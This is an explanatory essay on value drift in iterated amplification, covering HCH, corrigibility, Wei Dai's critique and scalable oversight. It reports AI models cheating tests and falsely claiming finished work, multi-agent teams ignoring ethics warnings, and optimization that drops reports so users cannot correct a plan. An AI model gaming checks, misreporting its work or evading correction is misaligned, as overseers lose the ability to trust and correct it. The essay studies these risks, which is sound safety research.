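# Value drift in amplified human overseers facing questions outside human experience

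## What is an amplified human overseer?

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that no person can do, or even judge, alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, developed it in a series of blog posts and in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The paper starts from the fact that training needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Economic policy is harder to judge. Someone could wait several years and look at growth, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

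The overseer is the person whose judgments train the model. Christiano proposes keeping a person in this role and giving them many AI assistants, which come from earlier runs of the same training process. The person working with these assistants is an amplified overseer. As the assistants get better, the overseer can handle harder questions.

The hope is that the overseer's values carry over as the ability grows. They might not, and the problem could start with the human. People formed their judgment on ordinary human problems, but the process may eventually apply that judgment to plans and moral questions that nobody has ever faced. Here, *value drift* means that the process's value judgments depart from those the overseer would endorse on careful reflection, because of the human part of the process and not because a model copied the human badly.

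### The loop

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new water plan is good. The *base overseer*, H, is the human whose judgment the evaluation process uses at every point.

1. H answers many small questions alone. Is this rainfall estimate plausible? Is it fair to charge a hillside district more for pumping?
2. A model, X₀, learns to imitate H's answers.
3. H takes on the whole water plan and splits it into pieces: what it costs, who runs short in a drought, what could go wrong. Copies of X₀ answer the pieces, and H combines their answers into a verdict. This step is *amplification*.
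4. A new model, X₁, learns to give that verdict directly, without the splitting and combining. This step is *distillation*.

One amplification followed by one distillation makes a *round*. In the next round, H works with copies of X₁, which can already judge a water plan, so H can attempt something bigger. In general, Xₙ₊₁ learns to imitate Amplify(H, Xₙ), which is H working with several copies of Xₙ. In practice the rounds can blur into one continuous process, in which a single model is trained toward a target that improves as the model does. The gain per round can be small. Christiano and colleagues note that even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, they still provide something worth learning from.

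The third step involves value judgments. The 2018 paper gives an example much like the water plan, a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. The human has to decide how to compare different benefits and which risks to accept, and facts alone can't settle those questions. The model is supposed to learn these value judgments from H along with the skill.

Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gave the scheme its other common name and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by training on the results of its own search. The comparison is helpful, but iterated amplification lacks an important check that Go provides. Go's rules settle who won, so a program that picks up a bad habit will lose games. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines answers, so if H's sense of a good answer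 goes wrong, nothing else in the loop will catch it.

### The limit of the process

If the rounds went on forever and every model copied its target perfectly, the process would settle at a point where one more round changed nothing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes this as the fixed point of the amplification step, a model X that gives exactly the answers Amplify(H, X) gives. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive name that describes it accurately.

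HCH is easiest to picture as a tree. A copy of H at the top has a question and can pass subquestions down to other copies of H, which can pass down further subquestions. Each copy returns its answer to the copy that asked. Each copy working on one question is a *node*. If every node asks ten questions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it contains a little over 1.1 million nodes.

Nobody will ever build HCH because, as Hubinger points out, reaching it would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. It matters because it rules out, by assumption, problems caused by a model learning the wrong thing. Every node in HCH is H, so any bad answer at the top has to come from H or from the way the copies of H work together. Hubinger therefore argues that HCH's safety depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow, and grants that they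 might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

### What stays the same between rounds

H would respond to a given message the same way in any round, whether the first or the fiftieth.

Each copy also gets a fresh start. It begins in the same state as every other copy, works for a limited time and stops. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody holding the whole picture. Part of the reason, as Yudkowsky understood it, is practical: the model needs many examples of H at work, and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a month. The fresh start also means that a copy in round fifty hasn't spent years growing tired, cynical or fond of power. (A flesh-and-blood H who sat through all the rounds would remember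 them. The fresh start belongs to the copies.)

Almost everything else changes. The questions get harder, the helpers get more capable, and the answers H reads come from systems that know far more than H does.

In a late round, H might have to judge a plan to settle other star systems that depends on how to weigh minds that can be copied. If a ship carries one settler and runs a million copies of that settler on arrival, do the copies count for a million times as much as the original? If half of them come out slightly wrong, is deleting them a repair or mass killing? H has opinions about water from paying water bills and living through a dry summer, but has never met a copied mind and knows the plan only through assistants' summaries.

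Machine learning researchers call this kind of gap a *distributional shift*, which means that the inputs a judge now receives differ from those that formed it or those used to test it. A program that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs may do badly on photographs taken at night, even though nothing inside it has changed. The same could be true of H, so showing that H responds as before does not establish that H's judgments are as good as before. How far it supports that conclusion is in dispute.

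### The inductive argument for safety

The argument that values are preserved through the amplification loop resembles a proof by induction, but nobody has defined its terms precisely enough to make it one.

The base case is X₀, which imitates H and is therefore aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the overseer wants. For the inductive step, suppose Xₙ is aligned. Then H working with copies of Xₙ should be aligned too, since a well-meaning person is directing well-meaning assistants. That system is also more capable than Xₙ, so it is well placed to train and check the next model. So Xₙ₊₁ is aligned, and the argument repeats.

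Yudkowsky, one of the proposal's best-known critics, accepts an idealised base case in which an exact imitation of a human has exactly that human's alignment. Christiano doesn't think perfect imitation is plausible and doesn't rest the proposal on it. They disagree about the inductive step. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a crowd of good people who each operate one small part of a computer. The computer can run any program, and if no one in the crowd understands the program, their goodness can't influence what it does.

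In the replies printed alongside Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano agrees that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", which would return the project to the problem it started with. Optimization here means a search for whatever scores best by some standard, and it is unaligned when the standard isn't the overseer's. Christiano also denies ever having argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. The narrower proposal is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. Christiano thinks that whether such combinations exist for hard problems depends on how far people can split up thinking, and that this should be settled by experiment. The inductive step therefore needs an argument beyond the claim that every agent in the tree means well.

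There is now some evidence that combining aligned parts can fail to produce an aligned whole in ordinary use. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve business and software tasks both to single AI models and to teams of them. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. In a task about increasing a bank's profit from consumer loans, the single model scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Part of the explanation closely resembles Yudkowsky's crowd: agents with narrow jobs did them without considering the overall problem, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. The result doesn't carry over directly to amplification, because these teams had assigned roles and a profit target, and no human H combined their answers. The gap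 was also much smaller on the consulting tasks with a newer model.

Making the induction preserve perfect agreement with H's values looks hopeless, because small errors would creep in at every round. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) proposes preserving a more forgiving property. An agent is *corrigible*, in this broad sense, if it helps the people in charge find and correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. An agent that has H's values slightly wrong can still be corrigible, because it doesn't take subtle knowledge of people to see that they don't want to be lied to. Such an agent would also want its successors to have H's values right, even where it has them wrong itself. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and this one to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to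 the path.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano expects that the compound system's values may drift as it grows more powerful, but argues that the system will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift becomes "large enough to disrupt corrigibility". The argument depends heavily on that condition, and it covers errors that H and the assistants can still recognise or at least suspect. It's less clear what they would notice with the star plan, because an odd view about copied minds might look to all of them like a considered answer to a new question.

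### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues built a small working version of the loop. They chose five puzzles typical of a computer science course, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. In another, the model receives a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must find where a given item ends up after many shuffles. This puzzle splits easily into smaller questions. One can find where an item lands after twenty shuffles by asking where it lands after ten, and then where an item starting from that position lands after ten more.

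A short hand-written algorithm, rather than a human, played H, splitting questions and combining answers. Since consulting a real H would be expensive, the researchers also trained a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions. Four processes ran in parallel. One recorded H working with the current model X, another trained H′ on those records, a third used H′ and X together to answer large numbers of questions, and the last trained X on those answers.

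H′ needed constant updating because it had to predict how H would respond to X's answers, and those answers kept changing. X answered at random at first and sensibly later, so an H′ trained only on the early records would have faced inputs unlike anything in them. This distributional shift was easy to fix by recording more of H's decisions, since H was the standard that H′ had to meet. The same fix isn't available when H faces unfamiliar inputs, because there is no wiser H whose decisions could be recorded.

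The loop learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. This showed that the training can be stable without an external measure of performance.

The experiments tested no value judgments. Every question had one right answer, and H was an algorithm the researchers wrote to split each puzzle correctly. It read short strings of symbols and couldn't be flattered or worn down. The paper says the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called the exploration preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from humans.

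### Amplified oversight in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still actively pursuing the broader idea of using AI to help people supervise AI, usually under the name *amplified oversight* or *scalable oversight*. It is part of the first line of defence in Google DeepMind's published safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan aims for feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it, which is close to the standard in the definition of value drift above. Shah and colleagues expect humans to stay involved so that human values prevail, but call the form of that involvement an open question. The plan gives iterated amplification a short paragraph. The researchers intend to work most heavily on debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws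 in each other's answers and a human judges. They leave goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence to future work.

Studies have also been done with real people, but they test only one round of help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, also from Google DeepMind, had paid raters check facts with an AI assistant, and found that the raters relied on it too much when it showed them its explanation, verdict and confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. They write that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement". A second round would require training a new assistant on the assisted raters' answers and giving it to them for a harder set of questions, which neither team did.

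No one seems to have published an account of running many rounds with real people in H's place. The water plan is more or less within reach of present methods, but for the star plan there are only arguments, and experiments on parts of the problem.

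## How can a person's values drift if the person stays the same?

Drift can come from a change in the messages H receives, even though H answers a given message the same way in every round. Let h(x) be the answer H gives to a message x, and r(x) the answer H would endorse after careful reflection. Both stay fixed from round to round, but h(x) and r(x) can differ much more often in a late round because the mix of messages has changed.

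Suppose, with invented numbers, that H misjudges 1% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones. H's error rate is then 1% in an early round, where every question is familiar, and 20.5% in a late round, where half are unfamiliar. If H were given the early questions again after the late round, the error rate on them would still be 1%.

H could do this badly because a principle can work for years without settling what to do in a new case. H applied the principle that everyone counts equally to the water plan. In a city, it makes no difference whether this means that every body counts equally or that every distinct life does, because each person has one of each. On the settlers' ship, it makes a large difference, because one settler and a million exact copies count as 1,000,001 on the first reading and, at the moment of copying, as one on the second. H has never had to choose between these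 readings. H will still answer if an assistant asks, but the answer may depend on how the assistant worded the summary. The answer would then be arbitrary, but every copy of H that read the same summary would give it.

### Kinds of drift

The process's verdicts can move away from H's earlier ones in four ways, and one of them is welcome.

In the case of the copied settlers, H is cooperating and trying to help but judges an unfamiliar question poorly. A node might approve deleting the defective copies and call it a repair, but be horrified by the decision after thinking about it for a month.

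A node can also stop cooperating. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes cases where this happens by chance from attacks, which are situations that reliably cause it. On one day in a million, a person might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Ten copies working together can tolerate one such failure, and if their bad days are independent, the chance that two or more fall on the same day is about 1 in 22 billion. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade the other nine too, so adding copies gives no protection.

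Sometimes a group goes wrong even though every node means well, as with Yudkowsky's crowd of good people operating a computer. In a smaller example from Christiano, one node asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values, and another asks what behaviour would be best according to that description. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they set up a search for whatever scores highest on a written description of the user's values, and the user may no longer be able to correct it. Christiano thinks H can't avoid this just by being sensible. H would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause this failure, and Christiano regards that as an open theoretical problem.

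Moral learning is the welcome kind of value change. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives the example of someone who thought eating meat was fine and later decides that it's wrong (*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, January 2026). If that person approves of the change on reflection, it isn't drift. Counting it as drift would mean freezing H's first opinions forever. But moral learning can look a lot like conversion from the outside, because in both cases a node reads an argument and changes its mind.

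All four differ from a model that imitates H badly. To check for bad imitation, one can show the real H a message that the model answered badly. If H does better, the model is at fault, and more examples of H's answers should help. If H gives the same bad answer, the model has imitated H accurately, and more examples would only reinforce the mistake. The test needs adjusting for a group that goes wrong, since each node's answer may look fine and the fault may appear only in the combined result.

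### Wei Dai's case

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, made the best-known case for worrying about the human part in two short 2018 posts, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists only seven posts, including these two, and Dai wrote four of them.

Machine learning systems tend to fail under distributional shift, when their inputs differ from those they were trained on. They also fail on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has searched for because they cause mistakes, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that a program mislabels. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. Humans are also a kind of learning machine, and nobody designed them with space settlement in mind. In a related exchange, Dai compared a human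 to a badly designed AI that nobody understands, full of security holes and confused about its own goals, and safe only in the sense that it has "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

The inductive argument for amplification assumes that humans are safe, then tries to prove step by step that AI systems remain safe when such humans train them and work alongside them. Dai warns against this approach. If the human isn't safe on later inputs, the base case holds only for the early ones.

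The first neglected problem Dai describes is that well-meaning AIs could corrupt human values by accident. They could give people power so quickly that people's moral development can't keep up, or put them in situations where their values give "essentially random answers". They could offer things that part of a person can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games and social media. They could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai grants that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expects AI to make them worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

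One of Dai's mechanisms fits amplification especially closely. An AI that tries to find out what people most want could, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples to their values. Suppose H's assistants draft a thousand versions of the star plan and present the one H rates highest. They have searched for a high h(x), while H would want a high r(x). The chosen plan may be excellent, or it may be the one whose faults H is worst at seeing. This can happen even if no assistant intends to deceive H.

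The other neglected problem is deliberate corruption. In a world with many AIs, some would serve people who gain by changing other people's values. Dai thinks that attack is easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started behaving in ways more useful to the attacker, and an AI can learn from that signal. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out but badly damage the person's moral development. People who are certain of simple values have an advantage over those who still hope to learn, because they can tell their AIs to block anything that might change their minds.

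Christiano pointed out in the discussion that humans have two roles in the scheme. Some train the process to reason helpfully, and others are the users whom the finished AI serves. Christiano agrees that the method needs a solution to safety problems in the trainers, and expects to need both better training and ways of using people that tolerate their remaining flaws. The users can't be replaced with highly trained supervisors, because the AI would then no longer be serving those users. H is in the trainers' position, so Dai's accidental problem falls mostly inside the amplification loop, while a good part of the deliberate problem concerns what happens to everyone else once such AIs exist.

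### What Christiano and Shah replied

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, by standards they would endorse themselves, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he asked what else the comparison with machine learning added, since the problem and the available solutions look quite different in humans than in software. He described the remaining disagreement as mild and quantitative, about how much work this problem deserves compared with others.

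Dai answered that the comparison had changed how large the problem seemed. Dai had previously thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but now thought that humans probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs. Testers can look for rare bugs, and H can learn to avoid them. But if the safe region is small, a process that keeps moving into new territory will soon leave it, and testers won't know where the edge was.

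The difference is real, but the analogy can't show which view is right. Dai gave no measurement of the region, and image classifiers are an odd guide to its size because they fail so easily.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, argued that adversarial examples fool programs even when the examples are very close to the data the programs learned from, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one in which humans evolved. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments. But people can also reason step by step and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should often be able to notice that a question is a trap.

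Dai thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But it could still be wrong very often in the short or medium run, and perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there. Persuasive but wrong arguments are the adversarial examples for this kind of thinking. Dai agreed that people have a useful safety mechanism, because intuition and reasoning check each other and a person feels confused when they conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward what they already want to believe, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where humans had already defeated this mechanism, and doubted that it would hold against stronger optimization. On balance, Shah agreed about persuasive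 arguments, but still thought the case was less obvious than for machines.

Another reader took the opposite view, trusting gut feelings over explicit reasoning. If a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people, gut feelings are what lead people to object. Dai replied with the example of a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved by accident. A player has no experience with such creatures on which to base a gut feeling, and leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

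Shah's historical evidence is strongest where experience exposes mistakes. A farmer who moves to a new climate and reasons badly will lose the crop. Carlsmith observes that ethics never provides such empirical feedback, so a good record in farming and engineering is weaker evidence of how human values will carry over. Dai's concession about time is also less reassuring in the tree, because each copy of H works only briefly and the long discussion has to happen across many copies.

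Dai still had this worry in 2026, writing in a reply to Carlsmith's essay on philosophy that human evaluations "do not seem safe when subjected to superhuman optimization power".

### Can someone's values be wrong by their own standard?

A reader of Dai's post raised a harder objection by asking what H's values could be wrong about if they are themselves the standard. A program, by contrast, can be wrong about a photograph because there is a fact about what it shows. The reader also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that any later preference would come from learning more facts rather than from an error in the values.

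Dai had no formal answer, but argued that some values are less arbitrary than others. Values learned in childhood in familiar situations, or with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Values extrapolated at random to an alien situation seem closer to those caused by the cosmic ray. Dai also suggested that values apply to a person's mental picture of the world, so when a situation is too strange, the picture fails before the values do. Ineffective charities may be an everyday example, since they appeal to the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation does.

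The point about mental pictures answers much of the objection. H can care about people exactly as before and still misjudge the star plan because H's idea of a copied mind is mistaken. The point doesn't cover a case in which H understands the plan but would approve or reject it depending on how the summary is worded. We can still call that a mistake without a theory of moral truth, because it violates H's own standard that wording shouldn't decide whether a million minds live or die.

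A person can get a question wrong in an afternoon and see the mistake a year later, after the plan has gone ahead. Another reader posed a dilemma that overlooks this delay: either people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values were never vulnerable.

### Three standards

Drift in H's verdicts has to be measured against some standard. One candidate is H's present verdicts. If that means H's verdicts at the moment of asking, nothing can ever count as drift, because a node that has just turned against the task is also giving its present verdict. If it means the verdicts H held before the first round, conversion counts as drift, but so does all moral learning, and H may have had no earlier verdict about copied minds to compare with. There are also general reasons to doubt that preferences are the right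 standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, that some values may have no common scale, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't address which preferences are acceptable.

Moral truth is a more demanding candidate for the standard by which to judge drift, and some philosophers think human opinion is a poor guide to it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that because people have a poor record on moral questions, an AI built to follow human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead. By the standard of truth, H hasn't drifted if H starts out wrong about animals and stays equally wrong for fifty rounds, though the result may be terrible. A process could also abandon everything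 H would ever endorse and happen to move closer to the truth.

The remaining candidate is what H would endorse on careful reflection, and the definition of value drift uses this one. It allows H to be wrong today without requiring anyone to know the moral truth. The table compares the three candidates. In it, "present verdicts" means the verdicts H held at the start.

| What happens | H's verdicts at the start | H's verdicts after reflection | Moral truth |
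|---|---|---|---|
| H misjudges copied minds | No verdict to compare with | Drift, if reflection would reject the answer | An error if the answer is false |
| A message turns a node against the task | Drift | Drift, unless H would endorse the change | Bad if it leads away from the truth |
| A well-meaning group goes wrong | Drift, if the result contradicts an early verdict | Drift, even if H approves at first glance | An error if the result is wrong |
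| H learns something moral | Drift | Not drift | An improvement only if the new view is truer |

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that a thing is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would value it after some idealising process, such as learning all the relevant facts and becoming consistent. This view handles simple mistakes well. For example, someone who wants a puppy to be happy would stop caring in that way on learning that the puppy is an unconscious robot. In other cases, it's unclear whether such reflection has corrected the person's values or replaced them.

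Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary AI whose goal of making paperclips is written in a known place inside it. Its builders could give it more knowledge and check that the goal was still there, but people have no such place to check. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will think that the book revealed something. It is unclear whether careful reflection includes reading it.

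A rule against value drift can't simply exclude powerful experiences. Shah brought up the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind, which most people would call learning. Carlsmith gives the example of a machine that produces bliss so intense that its users come to see time in it as the highest good. Both experiences change a person's values through what they feel like, and it's hard to state a rule that admits one and excludes the other.

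Someone has to choose the process, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of doing it. One option is to require full information, but a being that had it might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and its ideal world might make no sense to the person it started from. If people choose by their present views, the process can't correct those views, and many people are torn about how they want to reflect. Letting the idealised person choose is circular, and that person's approval is too easy to get, since even a victim of successful brainwashing could be convinced that the brainwashing was an excellent way to see the light.

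There is also no obvious limit on how much reflection to include. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values as what ten copies of them would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step, but the definition could just as well use a hundred copies or a billion years. This looks a lot like HCH. If someone defined H's reflective verdict as whatever the tree of copies eventually answers, the tree could never drift, whatever it answered, so the standard for drift has to come from outside the process being judged.

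Carlsmith doesn't conclude that reflection is useless, since different ways of reflecting might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For example, none of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves wants to devote everything to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake on any of their views. Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks there is no hidden answer to find, so people partly have to create their values by choosing.

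The 2026 essay applies a similar thought to AI. Carlsmith says there may be no objectively correct way to extend human moral concepts to new cases, and that people may still care about extending them in a way that is theirs. Carlsmith also cautions against treating every error as a catastrophe, since people often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe, and a borderline case may matter less because it's borderline. The danger is in mistakes that become permanent, which Carlsmith says could happen in early decisions about space colonization, among other places.

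A narrower but more usable standard is that a verdict has clearly drifted if nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would reject it. This test is easy to apply if H approves the star plan only because a summary left out that the copies can suffer. It may give no result on whether a million identical copies count a million times as much as one settler, since careful people could think about that for years and still disagree. In that case, H's answer would be a choice, and a single node would be making it in one short session for everyone the plan affects.

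## Can the overseer judge a plan too large for any person to follow?

H can judge the question about copied minds only if it reaches H. In a large tree, it might not, because most pieces of the star plan look like ordinary logistics.

### Down the tree and back

The top node asks whether to adopt the plan and passes down ten questions, including how to staff the settlements. The node that gets this question finds that each ship has room for one settler and each settlement needs a million workers, so it asks how to make up the difference. A node further down looks into copying and reports that half of the records come out slightly wrong. Another node has to say how to bring a batch of records up to standard using few resources, and it sensibly suggests deleting the bad ones and copying the good ones again.

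The answers then go back up. "Delete the bad records and copy again" becomes "correct the copying errors", then "staffing takes fourteen months", and the top node reads that staffing is feasible and on schedule. The plan now deletes half a million minds per settlement, and no node has considered whether that's acceptable. Every node did its job well, but the one that recommended deletion had no way of knowing that a "record" was a person.

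Some shortening is unavoidable. In the tree with ten questions per node and six levels below the top, the nodes below the top would write about 111 million words if each answer were 100 words long. One person reading eight hours a day would need about two and a half years to read them all. The top node reads 1,000 of those words, and a detail from the lowest level has to survive five rewrites to reach it. If each node independently kept a morally important detail nine times out of ten, the detail would reach the top 59% of the time. But the nodes are all copies of H, so they will tend to leave out the same things.

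An early critique of the method, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, has a simpler example of what a node can't see. An agent has to drive someone to an important meeting. Whether it's all right to run over a pigeon on the way depends on if it's a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon, and the task description doesn't specify which. Giving every node the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the work, and listing every possible tradeoff in advance would mean solving most of the alignment problem first.

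The same critique compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers. Whoever summarises the plan and predicts its effects can push H toward almost any decision, even with true statements. "The plan settles forty worlds with a crew of forty" and "the plan creates forty million people and deletes half of them" could both accurately describe the same plan. A bias shared by all the assistants would have the same effect, even if they didn't conspire. H may also forget to mention some values when deciding. Someone who cares about friendship but never says so might approve settlements that have no room for it.

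H can still have the top node send down a question like "Does any part of this plan end a life?" A commenter on the critique, who was working with the research group Ought, saw this as an advantage of the method, because splitting could isolate the moral problems in specific questions, which people could then test thoroughly. That should work well for concerns that H thinks to raise and the lower nodes recognise, but a node that treats the records as data will answer no to that question.

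### Two innocent questions

A plan can also go wrong even when the nodes remember to ask about values. Christiano gives a pair of harmless questions, "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" A node answering the second question takes the description of the user's values as final, although it's only a guess.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this leads to a plan that resists correction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the description is wrong in a way the user would notice from regular reports. A plan that includes reports scores 100 against the description if the user changes nothing, and 70 if the user steps in, because any change moves the plan away from the description. Its expected score is 91. The same plan without reports always scores 100, so a search for the best behaviour drops the reports, even though no node intended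 to keep the user uninformed.

Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of the approach. Christiano discussed the example further in the comments, where a reader suggested that the second question might be safe if the system optimized only mildly or used a good enough model of the user. Christiano disagreed: "It's just not a good question to be asking."

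Christiano's replacement begins with "Given that my best guess about the user's values are {V}" and goes on to "what should I do?" An agent with only a best guess has a reason to learn more, and a user who can object is a good source of information. In the invented example, suppose that when the description is wrong, the uncorrected plan is worth 20 to the user and the corrected plan is worth 90. The plan with reports is then worth 97 on average and the plan without them 76, so the agent keeps the reports.

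The same problem can come back in any subquestion, so changing one question isn't enough. Christiano says a node should never ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast. It should ask for the fastest way to do so corrigibly, or ask about the pros and cons while working out the method. If a node reasons backwards from its goal and reaches a step like making sure a meddlesome human can't interfere, it should notice the step is bad. Christiano thought carrying this through all the reasoning looked doable but wasn't sure, and admitted not knowing exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible. This approach would probably also need a bigger tree to perform as well.

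Dai wondered what the rewording had added. In ordinary value learning, an AI works out what people want and acts on it, and a sensible version would already allow for the AI's uncertainty. Dai had assumed that Christiano's original second question did so too, and asked, "Why doesn't this just collapse into value learning?" Christiano answered that amplification was the most plausible way to do value learning. He said that, unlike in a naive version, the nodes must keep harmful optimization out of every step of the reasoning, as well as get the goal right. Dai found this clearer and agreed that blocking such steps seemed "non-standard", but still didn't understand how people's grasp of the system's reasoning would survive distillation.

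The difference is real, but it depends on every node recognising a bad step. In the star plan, a node might be asked how the ships can save transmission power. It could recommend reporting home once a century instead of once a month. This would make it much harder for the people on Earth to correct the plan, even though no written step is about stopping them. The node would object only if it knew what the reports were for.

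### Mistakes that reviewers miss

H could try to catch such problems by reviewing the finished plan. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) gives reasons, in a related case, to expect this kind of review to become less reliable as AI does more of the work. The researchers consider a series of AI agents, each of which helps people research whether the next is safe. Each stage produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

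Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, but gets no such signal about the others. Suppose early drafts of a plan contain 100 mistakes, of which a reviewer can see 80. Training removes 75 of the visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones. That leaves 25 mistakes, 20 of them hidden, so the hidden share has risen from 20% to 80%. The reviewer now finds 5 mistakes instead of 80, and may conclude that the plans are sixteen times better.

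*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes an H who runs several assistants and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans that H will accept quickly. This process differs from choosing the best of a thousand drafts, though the two can work together. After a few rounds of this training, the assistants could be extremely good at getting H's approval, and H would be relying on the same assistants to find out whether anything was wrong.

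Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can present failure as success. They don't measure how often reviewers miss it, because the testers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible.

Reports that are individually sound can still produce false confidence when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next agent is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. For the star plan, suppose ten branches of the tree each check whether the settlements treat people well, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If all ten miss it, the top node receives ten reassuring reports. The chance of that is about one in ten million if the branches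 fail independently, but 20% if they all use the same mistaken definition of a person and so fail together.

Such links are hard to find. The agents may share training, the reviewers may share biases, and the research may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing reports in pairs won't always reveal the dependence. An assistant could pick out a few key reports for H to study closely, but H would then have to trust the assistant's judgment about which reports matter.

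They apply this directly to iterated amplification. Splitting a hard question into easier ones leaves some questions that still need judgment, such as how much weight to give one experiment. The split is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider whether this is true an open research question. They also think no existing method satisfactorily recombines uncertain, correlated answers.

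The paper presents an argument about AI safety research, not an experiment. Physicists believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in AI safety the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe, leaving no time for such a correction. The paper's argument probably applies more strongly to values. With the star plan, there may also be no experiment that could show H was wrong about the copies.

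### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a weaker overseer can check a stronger system. The researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating, the system used in chess, taken from a public leaderboard of AI models. A player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to win about one game in eleven. They then rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, and fitted lines showing how these skills rise with general ability.

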